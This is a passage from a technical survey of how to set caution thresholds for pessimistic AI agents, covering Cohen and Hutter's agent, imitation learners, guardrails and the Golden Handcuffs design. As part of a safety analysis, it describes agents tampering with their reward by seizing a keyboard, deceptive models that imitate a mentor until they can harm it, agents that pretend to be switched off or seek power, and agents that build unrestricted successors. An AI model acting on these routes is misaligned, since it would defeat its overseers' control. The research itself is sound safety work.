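At β = 0.99, seven extra bits of length are enough to exclude the satisfaction model, which leaves the agent with no reason not to seize the keyboard. Seven bits is about one character of text. A description of human satisfaction could easily be that much longer than a description of a keyboard, although a model that already simulates the operators might need little extra code to read off how they feel. More ordinary experience would not help, because the ratio of the two models' weights stays the same until someone tampers. If a pleased operator presses the wrong key, the satisfaction model must also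 account for such mistakes to avoid being ruled out, which makes it longer still.

Even so, pessimism makes the problem easier. In the interview with Hear This Idea, Cohen said that an agent would need an enormous built-in bias to be convinced of the benign reading of its reward. A pessimistic agent only has to keep the benign model in its set, which at β = 0.99 requires that model to be within about 6.6 bits of its rival. Under the total-weight rule, if models based on the satisfaction of different people have a combined weight of at least 1 − β, at least one of them stays in the set, even if none has that much weight alone.

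Including a benign model may still not prevent a brief experiment. For example, a policy might press a key once, continue to tamper if the reward is 1, and otherwise go back to work. With a discount factor of 0.99, losing one step's reward lowers this policy's value in the satisfaction model only from 0.80 to 0.792, provided that the operators forgive the agent. In the keyboard model, the policy is worth 1. If ordinary work is worth exactly 0.80 in both models, the agent declines the experiment by a margin of 0.008. But if the keyboard model predicts that the operators will sometimes forget to type, work might be worth only 0.75 in that model. The worst case is then 0.75 for work and 0.792 for the experiment, so the agent presses the key. When the reward arrives, the satisfaction model loses its weight, and the agent no longer has a reason to stop tampering.

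With enough experience, the predictions of the models in the set converge for ordinary work, so a gap of 0.05 would eventually shrink. The experiment would also be less attractive if operators reacted strongly to a single keypress. But a designer who relies on a moderate β has no guarantee of either. A β high enough for the safety theorem would probably rule out the first keypress, because it is unprecedented and has its own doom model.

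What the reward represents also matters. Cohen's interview includes a thought experiment about a magic box that displays a number for how good the world is. An agent that believed its reward was the true number on the box might still seek power to make sure things go well. A reward that represents the operators' satisfaction gives better protection, because people would presumably object to a takeover even if it were carried out on their behalf.

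### Why β does not measure likeness to the mentor

A moderate β need not keep the agent fairly close to its mentor, and raising β need not bring it closer. In Cohen and Hutter's coin-flip example, the mentor averages 3/4 by choosing evenly between heads, worth 1, and tails, worth 1/2, but the agent provably favours heads at every β.

1. By the theorem on performance, the value of the agent's policy is eventually at least 3/4, or as close to it as one likes.
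2. Consider a step at which the agent chooses tails. If heads never got ahead of tails after that, the best possible sequence would be tails, heads, tails, heads and so on. Because later rewards count for less, this is worth slightly under 3/4. With γ = 0.99 it is worth 0.7487.
3. Heads must therefore get ahead within a limited number of steps. Dividing the history into such stretches, with nothing but heads between them, gives an overall share above one half.

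The proof guarantees only a tiny excess. With γ = 0.99, the stretches are at most 734 steps long and the share of heads is at least 50.07%. An actual agent would probably choose heads nearly all the time once its plausible models agreed about the rewards. But even the guaranteed excess is enough that an observer comparing a fair coin with a very slightly biased one eventually becomes 99% sure that the coin is biased, which would rarely happen if the mentor made every choice.

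This is compatible with the safety theorem. The observer becoming 99% sure is an unprecedented event. If β is high enough to cover it, the agent is unlikely to cause it first, but it is certain to happen. So one of the mentor's own tosses very likely makes the observer 99% sure, and the agent is then free to favour heads. A high β can keep the agent from doing what the mentor would never do, but not from taking the mentor's higher-reward actions more often.

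A designer who wants to adjust how closely an agent resembles a person would need a different method. In the interview, Cohen described quantilization, which imitates a person on the condition that the result is better than, say, 90% of what that person would usually achieve. A stricter condition moves the agent from imitation towards optimisation. Quantilization has its own weakness, because an imitator can't predict a person's actions with complete certainty. It might give a one-in-a-million chance to strange actions that no person would take. If the designer then asks for the best one-in-a-trillion result, those actions are as available as the normal ones, and the agent is in effect optimising.

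## Testing a threshold in problems small enough to compute

If the list of models is short enough, a computer can calculate every posterior weight and show exactly which models a cutoff keeps. Researchers have done this for an imitator with about half a million mentor-models and for a safety check with about a thousand theories. Both use the relative-weight rule, in which a smaller α means more caution. The prior weight of the true model is known in both cases, so we can compare the theorems' conditions on α with the results.

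### An imitator that recommends restaurants

The imitation learner of Cohen and colleagues takes each action with a probability equal to the lowest that any plausible mentor-model assigns to it, and asks the mentor with the remaining probability. If three plausible models assign an action probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0, the learner never takes it on its own. So if the true mentor-model is in the plausible set, the learner never takes an action on its own that the mentor would never take.

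As before, the chance that the true mentor-model, with prior weight w, ever leaves the plausible set is at most α/w. The cost of a small α appears in the limit on queries. If $\theta_t$ is the probability of a query at timestep t and $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of possible actions, then

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\theta_t^3\Big] \;\le\; \frac{|\mathcal{A}|}{\alpha^3}\Big(\frac{24}{w}+12\Big)$$

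Because the cubes of the query probabilities have a finite sum, the query probability must go to zero, though it may do so slowly. If it fell like 1/√t, the cubes would add up to only about 2.6, but the expected number of queries would still grow without limit. Dividing α by ten multiplies the bound on the sum of cubes by a thousand.

Cohen and colleagues advise setting α "a few orders of magnitude" below w, but they have no general guidance for estimating w.

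In their toy example, the mentor works for a travel agency and recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. At each timestep, at most one client wants a recommendation. The mentor makes four yes-or-no choices: whether the restaurant should have many vegetarian dishes, a Michelin star, unfamiliar local specialities, and an Instagram-friendly look. For each client and each feature, the mentor says yes with a fixed probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1. That makes twelve unknown probabilities with three possible values each, or 3¹² = 531,441 mentor-models. A client quits once the recommendations so far are more than 100 times as probable under some other set of tastes than under the client's own. A client who always wants a Michelin star therefore quits after one recommendation without a star.

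With α = 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator averaged 486.75 ± 52.63 queries in 2¹⁵ (32,768) timesteps, over 20 runs with different random seeds. No client ever quit. In five timesteps out of eight nobody wants a recommendation, so the imitator made a query for roughly 4% of the recommendations it had to make.

This α is about 190 million times smaller than w, so it is much more cautious than their advice. It limits the chance of ever losing the true model to about 5 × 10⁻⁹. The theorem on queries gives no useful bound here, because it limits the sum of the cubes to 2.2 × 10⁵⁰, and a run of 32,768 timesteps cannot produce a sum above 32,768.

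Cohen and colleagues also prove that events the mentor would almost never cause remain unlikely when the imitator acts. In this example, their upper limit on an event's probability drops below 1 only if the mentor would cause the event with a probability under about one in 10 to the power of 10¹⁹. The theorem therefore gives no useful limit on the chance that a client quits over a slightly wrong mix of restaurants.

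The imitator did much better than its bounds because the mentor's answers are very informative. Suppose the mentor says yes to vegetarian dishes with probability 1/3. Each answer either doubles or halves the odds against the rival value of 2/3, providing a third of a bit of evidence on average. Pushing the rival below 10⁻¹⁴ takes 46.5 bits, or about 140 answers per client and 420 for all three, which is close to the number of queries in the test. By the same estimate, dividing α by ten adds only about 30 queries.

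The paper reports the posterior weights at timestep 1,000 of one run. We can use them to calculate how likely the imitator would have been to ask about the second client at other values of α, given the same history.

| α | Limit on the chance of ever losing the true model | Probability of a query about client 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | none | 0 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.53 | 33% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.0005 | 48% |
| 10⁻¹⁴ | 5 × 10⁻⁹ | 63% |

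From 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹⁴, the guarantee becomes a hundred million times stronger, while the query probability less than doubles. In a problem like this, a designer who is unsure about w can reasonably guess very low.

### If harmful models outweigh the true one

Caution has little downside in the toy example because every wrong model soon makes mistakes. In a 2021 online post, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Cohen presented the imitator as protection against wrong models that can go a long time without making mistakes. The inner alignment problem is that a learning process may select a model with goals of its own. Such a model could predict the mentor perfectly until a wrong prediction would serve those goals.

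Suppose harmful models of this kind have R times the weight of the true model. The true model's share of the weight then cannot rise above 1/(1 + R) until they err, so to keep the risk of losing the true model below δ, α has to be below about δ/(1 + R). If R is 2¹⁰⁰ and δ is 1%, α has to be below about 8 × 10⁻³³. Readers of the post argued with Cohen about how large R might be and how many queries such a small α would cause.

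One commenter described a hard case with N equally likely models, one of them true, and N decisions. On each decision, exactly one model's prediction differs from the rest. On only one decision is that model the true one, and there the action all the others predict would be disastrous. The imitator can't tell in advance which decision this is, so it has to ask the mentor N times. N equals 1/w, where w is the true model's prior weight, and the commenter thought w was probably below 2 to the power of −10¹⁴ for a realistic mentor.

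Cohen conceded that the algorithm does no better in this case and that the proven bound is even worse, but thought the case unrealistic. Cohen wrote that at least half of the models with more prior weight than the truth would fail to predict the paragraph Cohen was writing. As long as each observation removes a constant fraction of the wrong models, the number of queries grows only with the logarithm of 1/w. Once the remaining models can all predict the mentor, the number of queries depends on R instead.

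The commenter replied that if models are a trillion bits long, the true one might well need 100 bits more than an effective harmful one. R would then be about 10³⁰, and nobody could answer that many queries. Cohen's best guess was that the true model is shorter. Cohen reasoned that a harmful model has to predict the mentor and also compute when to deviate, so the part that predicts the mentor should be a shorter program on its own. The commenter pointed out that a program can be shorter than one of its own subroutines if it generates the subroutine and then runs it. The commenter added that if Cohen's guess were right, a designer could just use the most probable model. Cohen accepted this and described the work on inner alignment as a precaution in case the guess is wrong.

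Cohen and the commenter also disagreed about whether a large R means many queries. One query removes every model that errs at that timestep, whatever their combined weight. Cohen expected many harmful models to err at the same few important moments, because no single model gains by spreading the errors out to wear down the mentor. The commenter thought a competent harmful model would avoid moments when many others err, because a query is more likely then. Cohen answered that the imitator queries when plausible models disagree, rather than rationing its queries among the most important moments. With a low enough α, a harmful model therefore gains nothing by waiting, unless the operators tire of the queries and quietly raise α.

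Another participant described a scenario in which harmful models all copy the mentor until the true model has left the plausible set, then all make errors at the same time. Cohen replied that the true model never leaves if α is low enough, and leaves quickly if α is too high. Harmful models cannot displace the true model just by predicting equally well.

Cohen is right about safety, provided that the true model is on the list and α is low enough. The commenter's objection is about how often the agent must ask the mentor, which the discussion doesn't settle because nobody knows R. A proposal in the same thread reduces the number of queries in a simplified setting, where a mentor who never acts at random gives yes-or-no answers. It needs an upper limit h on the total prior weight of all harmful models and a lower limit w on the prior weight of the true one. The predictor answers only if all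 remaining models agree or if the weight behind one answer exceeds the weight behind the other by more than h. It asks the mentor roughly log(1/h) + h/w times, which is about a thousand for h = 0.001 and w = 10⁻⁶. However, h/w is at least R, and the first commenter gave a significant probability to R being 2¹⁰⁰ or more.

### A guardrail for a game that can explode

Bengio and colleagues use the relative-weight rule in a guardrail, a check that can block an agent's action in advance. For each action, the guardrail finds the highest probability of harm under any plausible theory and blocks the action if that probability is above a limit C. If α is below δ times the prior weight of the true theory, the guardrail has a probability of at least 1 − δ of never underestimating any action's risk at any timestep.

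The test uses a game with ten options. The reward for an option is the number of its features that a hidden ten-bit string marks as rewarded, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. If the reward exceeds a fixed limit, the game explodes and ends. The limit is the average, over many games, of the best option's expected reward, which is about 4.1. The most rewarding options are therefore also the most dangerous, as when a company's profits conflict with safety. The agent chooses at random but favours options with a higher expected reward. A game lasts at most 25 rounds and ends early if the guardrail blocks every option.

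Over 10,000 games for each guardrail, the results depended strongly on α:

- With α close to 1, the guardrail rarely blocked anything and explosions were frequent. The agent earned more for taking these risks, up to the point where early explosions cut too many games short.
- With α close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. This was true even when C was large.
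- With α in between, the guardrail performed much like one that averages over all theories, sometimes with more explosions and less reward, and sometimes the reverse.

There was thus no clear advantage over ordinary averaging in the middle range, where the agent could do something useful.

The size of the game explains much of this. There are 1,024 possible strings, all equally likely at first, so the theorem guarantees nothing unless α is below 1/1,024, and a 95% guarantee requires α below 0.00005. But at any α below 1/1,024, the plausible set starts with every string, including the one in which every feature adds to the reward. If that string is correct, an option with three features has a 13% chance of exploding, so with C = 0.1 the guardrail blocks every option with three or more features. In about 57% of games, it blocks all ten options and the game ends before the first move. Averaging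 over the strings would allow options with up to four features, and 99% of games have at least one such option.

The designer must also choose a second number, the guardrail's C. With C = 0.1, explosions were common even when Bengio and colleagues gave a guardrail the true string. An agent that takes a 10% risk in each of 25 rounds has a 93% chance of an explosion. At C = 0.001, the chance over the same 25 rounds would be at most 2.5%.

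To compare the estimated risks with the true ones, a separate check had the agent pick options uniformly, with no blocking and no explosions. At larger values of α, the highest plausible estimate was above the true risk far more often than the theorem guarantees. But this high overall rate came from the less dangerous options. For options with a true risk of 50%, a large α usually gave an estimate that was too low. A designer who looked only at how often the guardrail overestimated the risk would have thought these settings much safer than they were.

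### The strength of pessimism in a language model

Nobody can list the plausible set for a language model, but researchers can vary the strength of a penalty on unfamiliar answers. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) does this for best-of-N sampling with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from 2024. A second network learns to predict a reward model's internal features on typical answers, and its prediction error serves as the penalty. The penalty's weight runs from 0, where only the estimated reward counts, to 1, where only familiarity counts. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

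| Weight of the penalty | Best accuracy at any N | Accuracy at N = 512 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.9% | 71.2% |
| 0.2 | 79.5% | 72.5% |
| 0.4 | 80.3% | 76.0% |
| 0.6 | 81.5% | 80.2% |
| 0.8 | 82.1% | 81.0% |
| 1 | 81.3% | 79.8% |

Without the penalty, accuracy falls by 7.7 points as the number of candidate answers grows, because a larger pool contains more answers that the reward model overrates. With a penalty weight of 0.8, accuracy falls by only 1.1 points. The paper concludes that the method doesn't need careful tuning, which seems fair for GSM8K, since every weight from 0.6 to 1 works well.

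The best weight did not carry over to other tasks, though. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems, accuracy at N = 512 was 1.7% with the reward alone, 11.0% with a mixture, and 22.1% with the penalty alone. The penalty alone also did best on MATH-500, a set of harder mathematics problems. The second network had been trained only on GSM8K, and the reward model was less reliable on the harder tasks, so ignoring it discarded less useful information.

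The choice of what to measure mattered as much as the weight. When the second network had to predict the features of a random network instead, accuracy on GSM8K at a weight of 0.8 was 74.9% rather than 81.0%, and no other weight made up the difference.

These experiments set the strength of pessimism by counting correct answers, which works for mistakes that are common and easy to recognise. They don't show how much pessimism would prevent a mistake that happens once in a million answers.

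### Recognising a bad setting

A designer can usually see when a cutoff is too cautious, because the guardrail blocks every option before the first move or the agent keeps asking the mentor even though the answers almost always match its leading model. But a persistently high query rate does not prove that the cutoff is cautious enough. The plausible models may constantly make different predictions about restaurants while the model that predicts a disaster is missing from the set.

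Signs of too little caution are harder to find, because something has to go wrong, or nearly wrong, before anyone can notice. If the mentor takes an action to which every plausible model gave zero probability, the true model cannot have been in the set. Another sign is performance that gets worse as the agent searches through more options, as in the language-model test without a penalty. In a small game where they know the true risks, researchers can also check estimates of harm separately for the most dangerous actions.

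Rare failures may not appear in a test of ordinary size. If a client quit in 14% of runs, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing no client quit in 20 runs. Researchers would need about 600 million runs in which the true mentor-model never left the set to confirm, with 95% confidence, that it leaves with probability at most 5 × 10⁻⁹.

For some failures, even that many runs would be useless. A reader of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* imagined ten billion equally likely mentor-models, only one of them true. The others predict the mentor perfectly until a moment when the mentor is distracted, and then they all output an action that kills the mentor. With α = 10⁻⁴, the plausible set holds only 10,000 models, and the true one is almost certainly not among them. With α = 10⁻¹¹, it holds all ten billion. Until the critical moment, both imitators act identically and neither asks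 any questions. Then the imitator with the smaller α asks the mentor what to do, and the other one kills the mentor. Its later queries get no response, so it gradually drops every model that predicts one. After that, it predicts the mentor's behaviour perfectly and stops asking.

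## Replacing the threshold with a very low imagined reward

Any cutoff can exclude the one model that correctly predicts a disaster, and the agent's behaviour may give no sign of this until it is too late. The Golden Handcuffs agent of Ebtekar and Cohen averages over all its world-models, as an ordinary Bayesian agent does, with no cutoff or plausible set. But some of its models predict a reward far below anything the real world gives. The designer chooses how low this imagined reward can go, and that number replaces β.

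### An average that includes a very bad outcome

The real rewards lie between 0 and 1, while the agent's models may predict rewards as low as −L, where L is a large number. After a long run of ordinary rewards, the agent expects similar rewards to continue. These are near the top of the range it considers possible, so it could lose much more than it could gain by trying anything new. Only the proportions matter, so with L = 99 the designer could instead let the models predict rewards from 0 to 1 and rescale the real rewards to lie between 0.99 and 1.

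Suppose that the two disaster models in the garden example now predict a reward of −L forever. Model C (weight 0.11) predicts this if the agent sprays, and model D (weight 0.04) predicts it whatever the agent does. All other values stay the same.

| L | Expected value of the usual routine | Expected value of spraying | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.75 | the agent sprays |
| 9 | 0.31 | −0.60 | the agent weeds by hand |
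| 42 | −1.01 | −5.55 | a mentor chooses |

The agent yields to a mentor whenever the expected value of its best policy is −1 or less. If disaster has a posterior probability of p whatever the agent does, and everything else is worth at most 1, then

$$V \;\le\; (1-p)\cdot 1 + p\cdot(-L) \;=\; 1-(L+1)\,p$$

This upper limit reaches −1 when p = 2/(L + 1). With L = 2²⁰, or about a million, a probability of two in a million is enough for a handover. A smaller probability of disaster, such as one in ten million, still lowers an option's value by about 0.1, so the agent would give up a tenth of the full reward to avoid that risk.

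Averaging removes two of the problems with cutoffs. Splitting a model into two copies doesn't change the average, so duplicates cannot change the action. A danger spread across a thousand models with a weight of 0.0001 each also counts as a 10% danger, and an agent with L = 19 or more would not take the action that causes it.

However, the protection comes entirely from models that predict rewards below the real range, so ordinary losses get no special treatment. If model C predicted a reward of 0.05 after spraying instead of −L, the agent would use the 0.05 unchanged, and an agent that considered only models A to C would spray for any value of L.

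Sun, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping*, obtained a similar effect in neural networks that learn the total future reward of each action. Such a network usually starts with estimates near zero. Adding 1 to every reward, with a discount factor of 0.99, raises the true totals by 100, but the estimates for actions missing from the data may stay low, which leads the learner to prefer actions that the data covers. Adding a constant improved learning from recorded data, while subtracting one encouraged exploration. The method is a practical technique similar to the Golden Handcuffs idea, but it depends on how the network generalises and has no guarantee about unprecedented events.

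### When a mentor takes over

The part of the agent that maximises expected reward, the optimiser, is a version of AIXI. AIXI is an idealised agent, defined by Hutter, that averages over all worlds a computer program could approximate and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. Ebtekar and Cohen add the low rewards and one or more mentors. At each timestep t, the agent does the following:

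1. If a mentor is in the middle of a run of several steps, the mentor continues.
2. Otherwise, the agent calculates the expected value of its best policy. If this is −1 or less, a mentor takes the next step.
3. Whatever that value is, with probability $t^{-1/3}$ the agent instead picks a mentor at random, who acts for $\ln t / (6(1-\gamma))$ steps.
4. If neither condition brings in a mentor, the optimiser acts.

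The random runs let the agent learn from its mentors even when it sees no danger. They have to be long because a mentor's strategy may bring benefits only after many steps, and they get longer over time so that the agent misses less and less of those benefits.

Several details could change without much effect. Ebtekar and Cohen expect similar behaviour if the agent instead checks directly for a substantial probability of disaster in the near future. Another variant keeps all predicted rewards between 0 and 1 but assigns −L whenever a model stops producing output. This corresponds to a pessimistic way of averaging that Wyeth and Hutter (2025) studied in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. They note that treating missing output as ignorance doesn't by itself justify pessimism, so assigning −L is still the designer's choice.

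### Measuring how new a moment is

Ebtekar and Cohen use stopping complexity, their measure of novelty, to show when the agent hands over control. Stopping complexity is the length of the shortest program that reads the history and halts exactly at the present moment. A low value means the moment is very novel.

Vovk and Pavlovic (2016), in *Universal probability-free prediction*, introduced the idea for a theory of prediction in which a law of nature is a program that halts when observations contradict it. Andreev, Posobin and Shen (2017), in *Plain stopping time and conditional complexities revisited*, explain the idea with directions for a driver on a long road. "Take the N-th exit" needs about log₂ N bits. "Take the first exit after the first bridge" has a fixed length, however far away the bridge is. "Take the last exit before the bridge" is not allowed, because a driver passing that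 exit cannot yet know it is the last one.

A gardener can easily single out the first frost this way, but not the last warm evening before it, because nobody knows that evening that frost will follow.

A related quantity, the stopping probability, is the chance that a program made of random bits would halt exactly now. It is the sum of 2^(−length) over all programs that halt at this moment. A random program can halt only once, so the stopping probabilities of all the moments in a lifetime add up to less than 1, and only a limited number of moments can be very novel.

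### Why the optimiser does not cause a simple event first

Let K(E) be the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises an event E. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that there is a constant C such that, if

$$L \;\ge\; 2^{K(E)+C}$$

then the optimiser never causes E before a mentor does. Like Cohen and Hutter's proof, theirs uses hypotheses that predict doom after the event, but it combines these hypotheses in a different way:

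1. Take any program that has predicted the history correctly so far, and any second program that halts at this moment.
2. A fixed piece of code can join them into a new world-model. It copies the first program's predictions until the second halts, and then predicts a reward of −L forever.
3. Such a combination exists for every program that fits the history. Together, the combinations have a share of the posterior weight at least equal to the stopping probability of the present moment, divided by 2 to the power of the length of the joining code.
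4. If this share is 2/(L + 1) or more, the expected value is −1 or less and a mentor acts.

The same calculation applies just after an action. If an action would make E happen for the first time, its expected value is −1 or less, so the optimiser either has a better action available or has already yielded. The agent is therefore cautious both when something new has happened and when its next action would cause something new. If a mentor accidentally causes a recognisable catastrophe, a mentor stays in control at the next step and can take precautions or shut the agent down.

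The third step does not depend on the true model's weight, so the result holds in every possible history.

As with β, setting L well above what the first occurrence requires also covers repetitions. Multiplying L by 1,024 covers roughly the first 37 occurrences.

The constant C includes the length of the joining code and depends on the programming language used to measure complexity. Changing the language changes program lengths by at most a constant, which many results in the theory of prediction can ignore. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that the choice of language matters a great deal for an agent that acts. For any computable policy, they construct a prior under which AIXI expects to go to "hell", with zero reward forever, if it deviates from that policy. With the parameter in their construction set to 0.01, hell has about 99% of the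 weight, and AIXI never deviates as long as it expects the policy to earn more than 0.01. AIXI keeps expecting hell because following the policy gives it no evidence about what would happen if it deviated.

The Golden Handcuffs agent is designed to use the same kind of fear, and with L = 2²⁰ it needs a weight of only two in a million. Its guarantee therefore depends on the choice of language, as the recipe for β does. If the language has a very short description of some harmless action, the agent could also rule out that action for no good reason.

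### How often the mentors have to act

Handovers for safety have a finite expected total over the agent's whole lifetime, provided that the real rewards are never negative and the true model is on the agent's list:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{number of safety handovers}] \;\le\; \frac{L}{1-\gamma}\,\ln\frac{1}{w(\mu)}$$

Suppose γ = 0.99, w(μ) = 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and L = 2²⁰. Then 1/(1 − γ) is 100 and ln(1/w(μ)) is about 69.3, so the bound is about 7.3 × 10⁹ handovers. At one decision per second, that many steps would take 230 years.

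This is an upper bound, not a forecast. Whenever the agent assigns some probability to a negative reward that doesn't arrive, a predictor that had ruled out negative rewards would have done slightly better. Because the true model has a prior weight of w(μ), the agent cannot do worse than such a predictor by more than ln(1/w(μ)) on average. The probabilities it wrongly gives to a negative reward at the next step therefore add up to at most 69.3 over its lifetime. Those it wrongly gives to negative rewards at later steps count for more, and with discounting the total is at most about 6,930. Each handover adds at least 1/L to this total, so there can be at most 6,930 × L handovers.

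The number of handovers reaches the bound of seven billion only if each one uses about a millionth of a unit. A handover at which the agent gives a 10% discounted probability to negative rewards uses as much as 100,000 of the smallest ones. The safety proof forces a handover at 524,288 moments at most, because the stopping probabilities add up to less than 1. The true number could therefore be far below the bound, but it won't be close to zero, because harmless novelty, such as the arrival of an easily described timestep, also causes handovers.

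The table keeps the same γ and w(μ) and shows what happens when the event or the constant is larger.

| K(E) + C | Smallest sufficient L | Probability of disaster that guarantees a handover | Upper bound on expected safety handovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.0 × 10⁶ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.3 × 10⁹ |
| 50 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 7.8 × 10¹⁸ |
| 120 | 1.3 × 10³⁶ | 1.5 × 10⁻³⁶ | 9.2 × 10³⁹ |

The random runs have a separate cost, which doesn't depend on L. In the first T steps, mentors spend an expected number of steps on them that grows at most like T^(2/3)·log T. As a share of all steps this goes to zero, but slowly. With γ = 0.99 and no safety handovers, the schedule gives roughly these figures:

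| Timestep | Chance of starting a run | Length of a run | Share of steps that mentors take |
|---|---|---|---|
| one thousand | 10% | 115 | 93% |
| one million | 1% | 230 | 70% |
| one billion | 0.1% | 345 | 26% |
| one trillion | 0.01% | 461 | 4% |

At one decision per second, the agent would reach its billionth step after 32 years and would still be leaving a quarter of its decisions to mentors. The algorithm can use a sparser schedule, but the theorem about performance covers only this one.

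### How well the agent performs

In that theorem, Ebtekar and Cohen compare the agent at each step with the best mentor who could take over from the same situation, excluding mentors whom the agent almost never picks for its random runs. The number of steps, among the first T, at which this best mentor would do noticeably better grows more slowly than T to any power above 2/3. In the long run, the agent therefore matches or outdoes its best mentor at nearly every step. The result for Cohen and Hutter's agent covers only a single mentor and holds only in the limit, with no rate.

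The rate is a theoretical advance, but it gives no useful numbers when L is large. The theorem bounds the sum of the squared shortfalls. Each is at most 1, so their sum over T steps cannot exceed T even without the theorem. With one mentor and the values from the example, the theorem's bound is about 3.1 × 10¹⁴ × T^(2/3) for large T, which is lower than T only after about 3 × 10⁴³ steps.

Each extra bit of protection doubles L, roughly quadruples the limit on the squared shortfalls, and multiplies the number of steps before that limit is informative by 64. As with the bound on safety handovers, the agent may do much better than this, but a designer cannot determine from the proof how much better.

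### L compared with β

| | Cohen and Hutter's agent | Golden Handcuffs agent |
|---|---|---|
| Source of caution | the worst case in the plausible set | an average that includes rewards of −L |
| Condition for protection against E | 1 − β ≤ δ·c_E·w(μ) | L ≥ 2^(K(E)+C) |
| Strength of the guarantee | probability of at least 1 − δ | every history |
| Quantities the designer must guess | c_E and w(μ) | K(E) and C |
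| Limit on requests to mentors | the probability goes to zero at an unknown rate | explicit bounds |

The safety condition for L no longer contains w(μ), which accounted for about 30 of the 38 nines in the earlier example. The true model's weight still affects the bound on safety handovers, but only through its logarithm. If the true world takes 200 bits to describe instead of 100, this bound doubles, whereas with the threshold, the permitted 1 − β would shrink by a factor of 10³⁰. A designer who underestimates the world's complexity may therefore see more handovers than expected, but the safety condition will still hold.

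Part of this improvement comes from the prior, not from replacing β. With a prior based on program length, the shortcut of adding up the doomed versions of all programs also removes w(μ) from the condition on β. For a 20-bit event, the condition then gives a β of about 0.999999, which leaves out one millionth of the weight, while the new agent needs an L of about a million. With these settings, the two agents are nearly equally cautious.

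L does have an advantage with delayed harm, such as the treatment that kills the soil after 500 days. A doom model with zero reward hardly lowers the value of that plan, but a reward of −L can still matter after discounting. With γ = 0.99, a delay of 500 steps shrinks that reward by a factor of 152, so an L that is 152 times larger, or about seven more bits, gives the plan a value of −1 or less. This works only if the agent's models predict that the soil will die. If they assign that outcome a 10% chance, L has to be another ten times larger.

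The trade-off is also more explicit with L than with β. Raising L by a factor of 1,000 protects against events that take ten more bits to describe, and it multiplies the bound on safety handovers by 1,000. A designer could calculate the benefit of adding another nine to β but had no such formula for the downside. However, the designer knows K(E) no better than c_E, and Ebtekar and Cohen prove only that a suitable C exists. An estimate that is 30 bits too low makes L a billion times too small for the guarantee.

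### Remaining problems with the design

No computer can run the exact agent, because it averages over all computable worlds. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest that neural networks may approximate this kind of average well enough for a practical version, but a large L makes small errors important. Suwandi shows that, for a version that plans a limited number of steps ahead, the expected value multiplies errors in the predicted probabilities of whole histories by L + 1. A designer can allow for this by raising the threshold for handovers, so that the approximate agent defers whenever the exact one would. With L = 2²⁰, the predicted probabilities must then be guaranteed accurate to within about two in a million. Otherwise, the raised threshold is at least 1, the highest possible value, and the agent always defers.

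Like Cohen and Hutter's agent, this one cannot tell good novelty from bad. If E is an achievement that is beyond the mentors' abilities but simple enough to describe, an L that protects against disasters that are equally simple to describe also prevents the optimiser from reaching E. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest using more capable or more adventurous mentors, if formal verification can establish that these mentors are safe. That would move much of the safety problem to the mentors.

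The optimiser also plans as if no mentor would ever take over. This removes one reason to resist a handover, but the agent then plans with a false picture of its future. Ebtekar and Cohen compare it with an agent that ignores its off switch when planning. If that agent learns that its operators expect the switch to work and would scrap the agent otherwise, it might pretend to be off when someone presses the switch, and might seek power to avoid having to pretend. Ebtekar and Cohen expect, but have not proved, that their own agent is more robust, because a handover depends on the agent's estimate of value and a mentor can then redirect it or shut it down.

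A mentor may also take over too late, after the agent has built a successor without its restrictions. Controlling the original agent may not give the mentor any power to stop the successor. The safety theorem covers the event "the agent has just built an unrestricted successor" if L is large enough for that event, but a program that recognises every form such a successor could take might be very long. Ebtekar and Cohen list ways of preventing unsafe successors as future work. They also want more theory alongside the experiments, to predict whether a good result would carry over to other situations.

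## Looking for a principle that would fix the threshold

Whether the setting is β or L, the theorems don't fix its value, so the designer has to choose it. Economists, philosophers and statisticians have long studied similar choices, because anyone who plans for the worst case has to decide which cases to consider. Several of their rules give a definite cutoff for events with a track record, but it is harder to set one for events that have never happened.

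### Raising the threshold with the stakes

*Unreliable probabilities, risk taking, and decision making* (Gärdenfors and Sahlin, 1982) proposed a rule that closely resembles Cohen and Hutter's. A person who is unsure of the probabilities considers several probability distributions and judges how reliable each one is. The person discards those below some level of reliability and picks the option whose lowest expected utility under the rest is highest. The level depends on how much epistemic risk (the risk of discarding the correct distribution) the person will accept. For the pessimistic agent, the corresponding risk is that the true model drops out of the plausible set. The rule does not determine how much epistemic risk to accept.

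*Confidence and decision* (Hill, 2013) makes the level depend on what is at stake. In Hill's example, a regional governor must decide whether to allow a factory whose fumes could damage the local maize. Experts disagree somewhat, but most put the probability that the fumes reach the fields at 10⁻⁵ or less, and the governor approves the factory. The project falls through, and someone proposes growing genetically modified maize on the same land. The probability that its pollen reaches the other fields is the same, because it depends on the same winds, but the possible benefits and damage are both a thousand times larger. The governor now hesitates to rely on the experts' figure.

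An agent that always uses the same set of distributions cannot behave like this. Hill shows why with an urn of a million balls. The governor knows for certain that at most 10,000 are red, and advisers estimate that at most ten are. The governor can bet that a ball drawn from the urn will be blue.

| Bet | Result if blue | Result if red | Worst-case average with up to 10,000 red balls | Worst-case average with up to 10 red balls |
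|---|---|---|---|---|
| small | +$10,000 | −$1 million | −$100 | +$9,989.90 |
| large | +$10 million | −$1 billion | −$100,000 | +$9,989,900 |

With either set, multiplying the payoffs by a thousand multiplies the worst case by a thousand, so the governor must accept both bets or refuse both. Hill's rule lets the governor trust the advisers on the small bet and ignore them on the large one. It starts with a series of sets of probability distributions, each containing the one before. A function D, which Hill calls the cautiousness coefficient, assigns a larger set to higher stakes. The value of an option f is then

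$$\min_{p\,\in\,D(\sigma(f))}\;\sum_s p(s)\,u(f(s))$$
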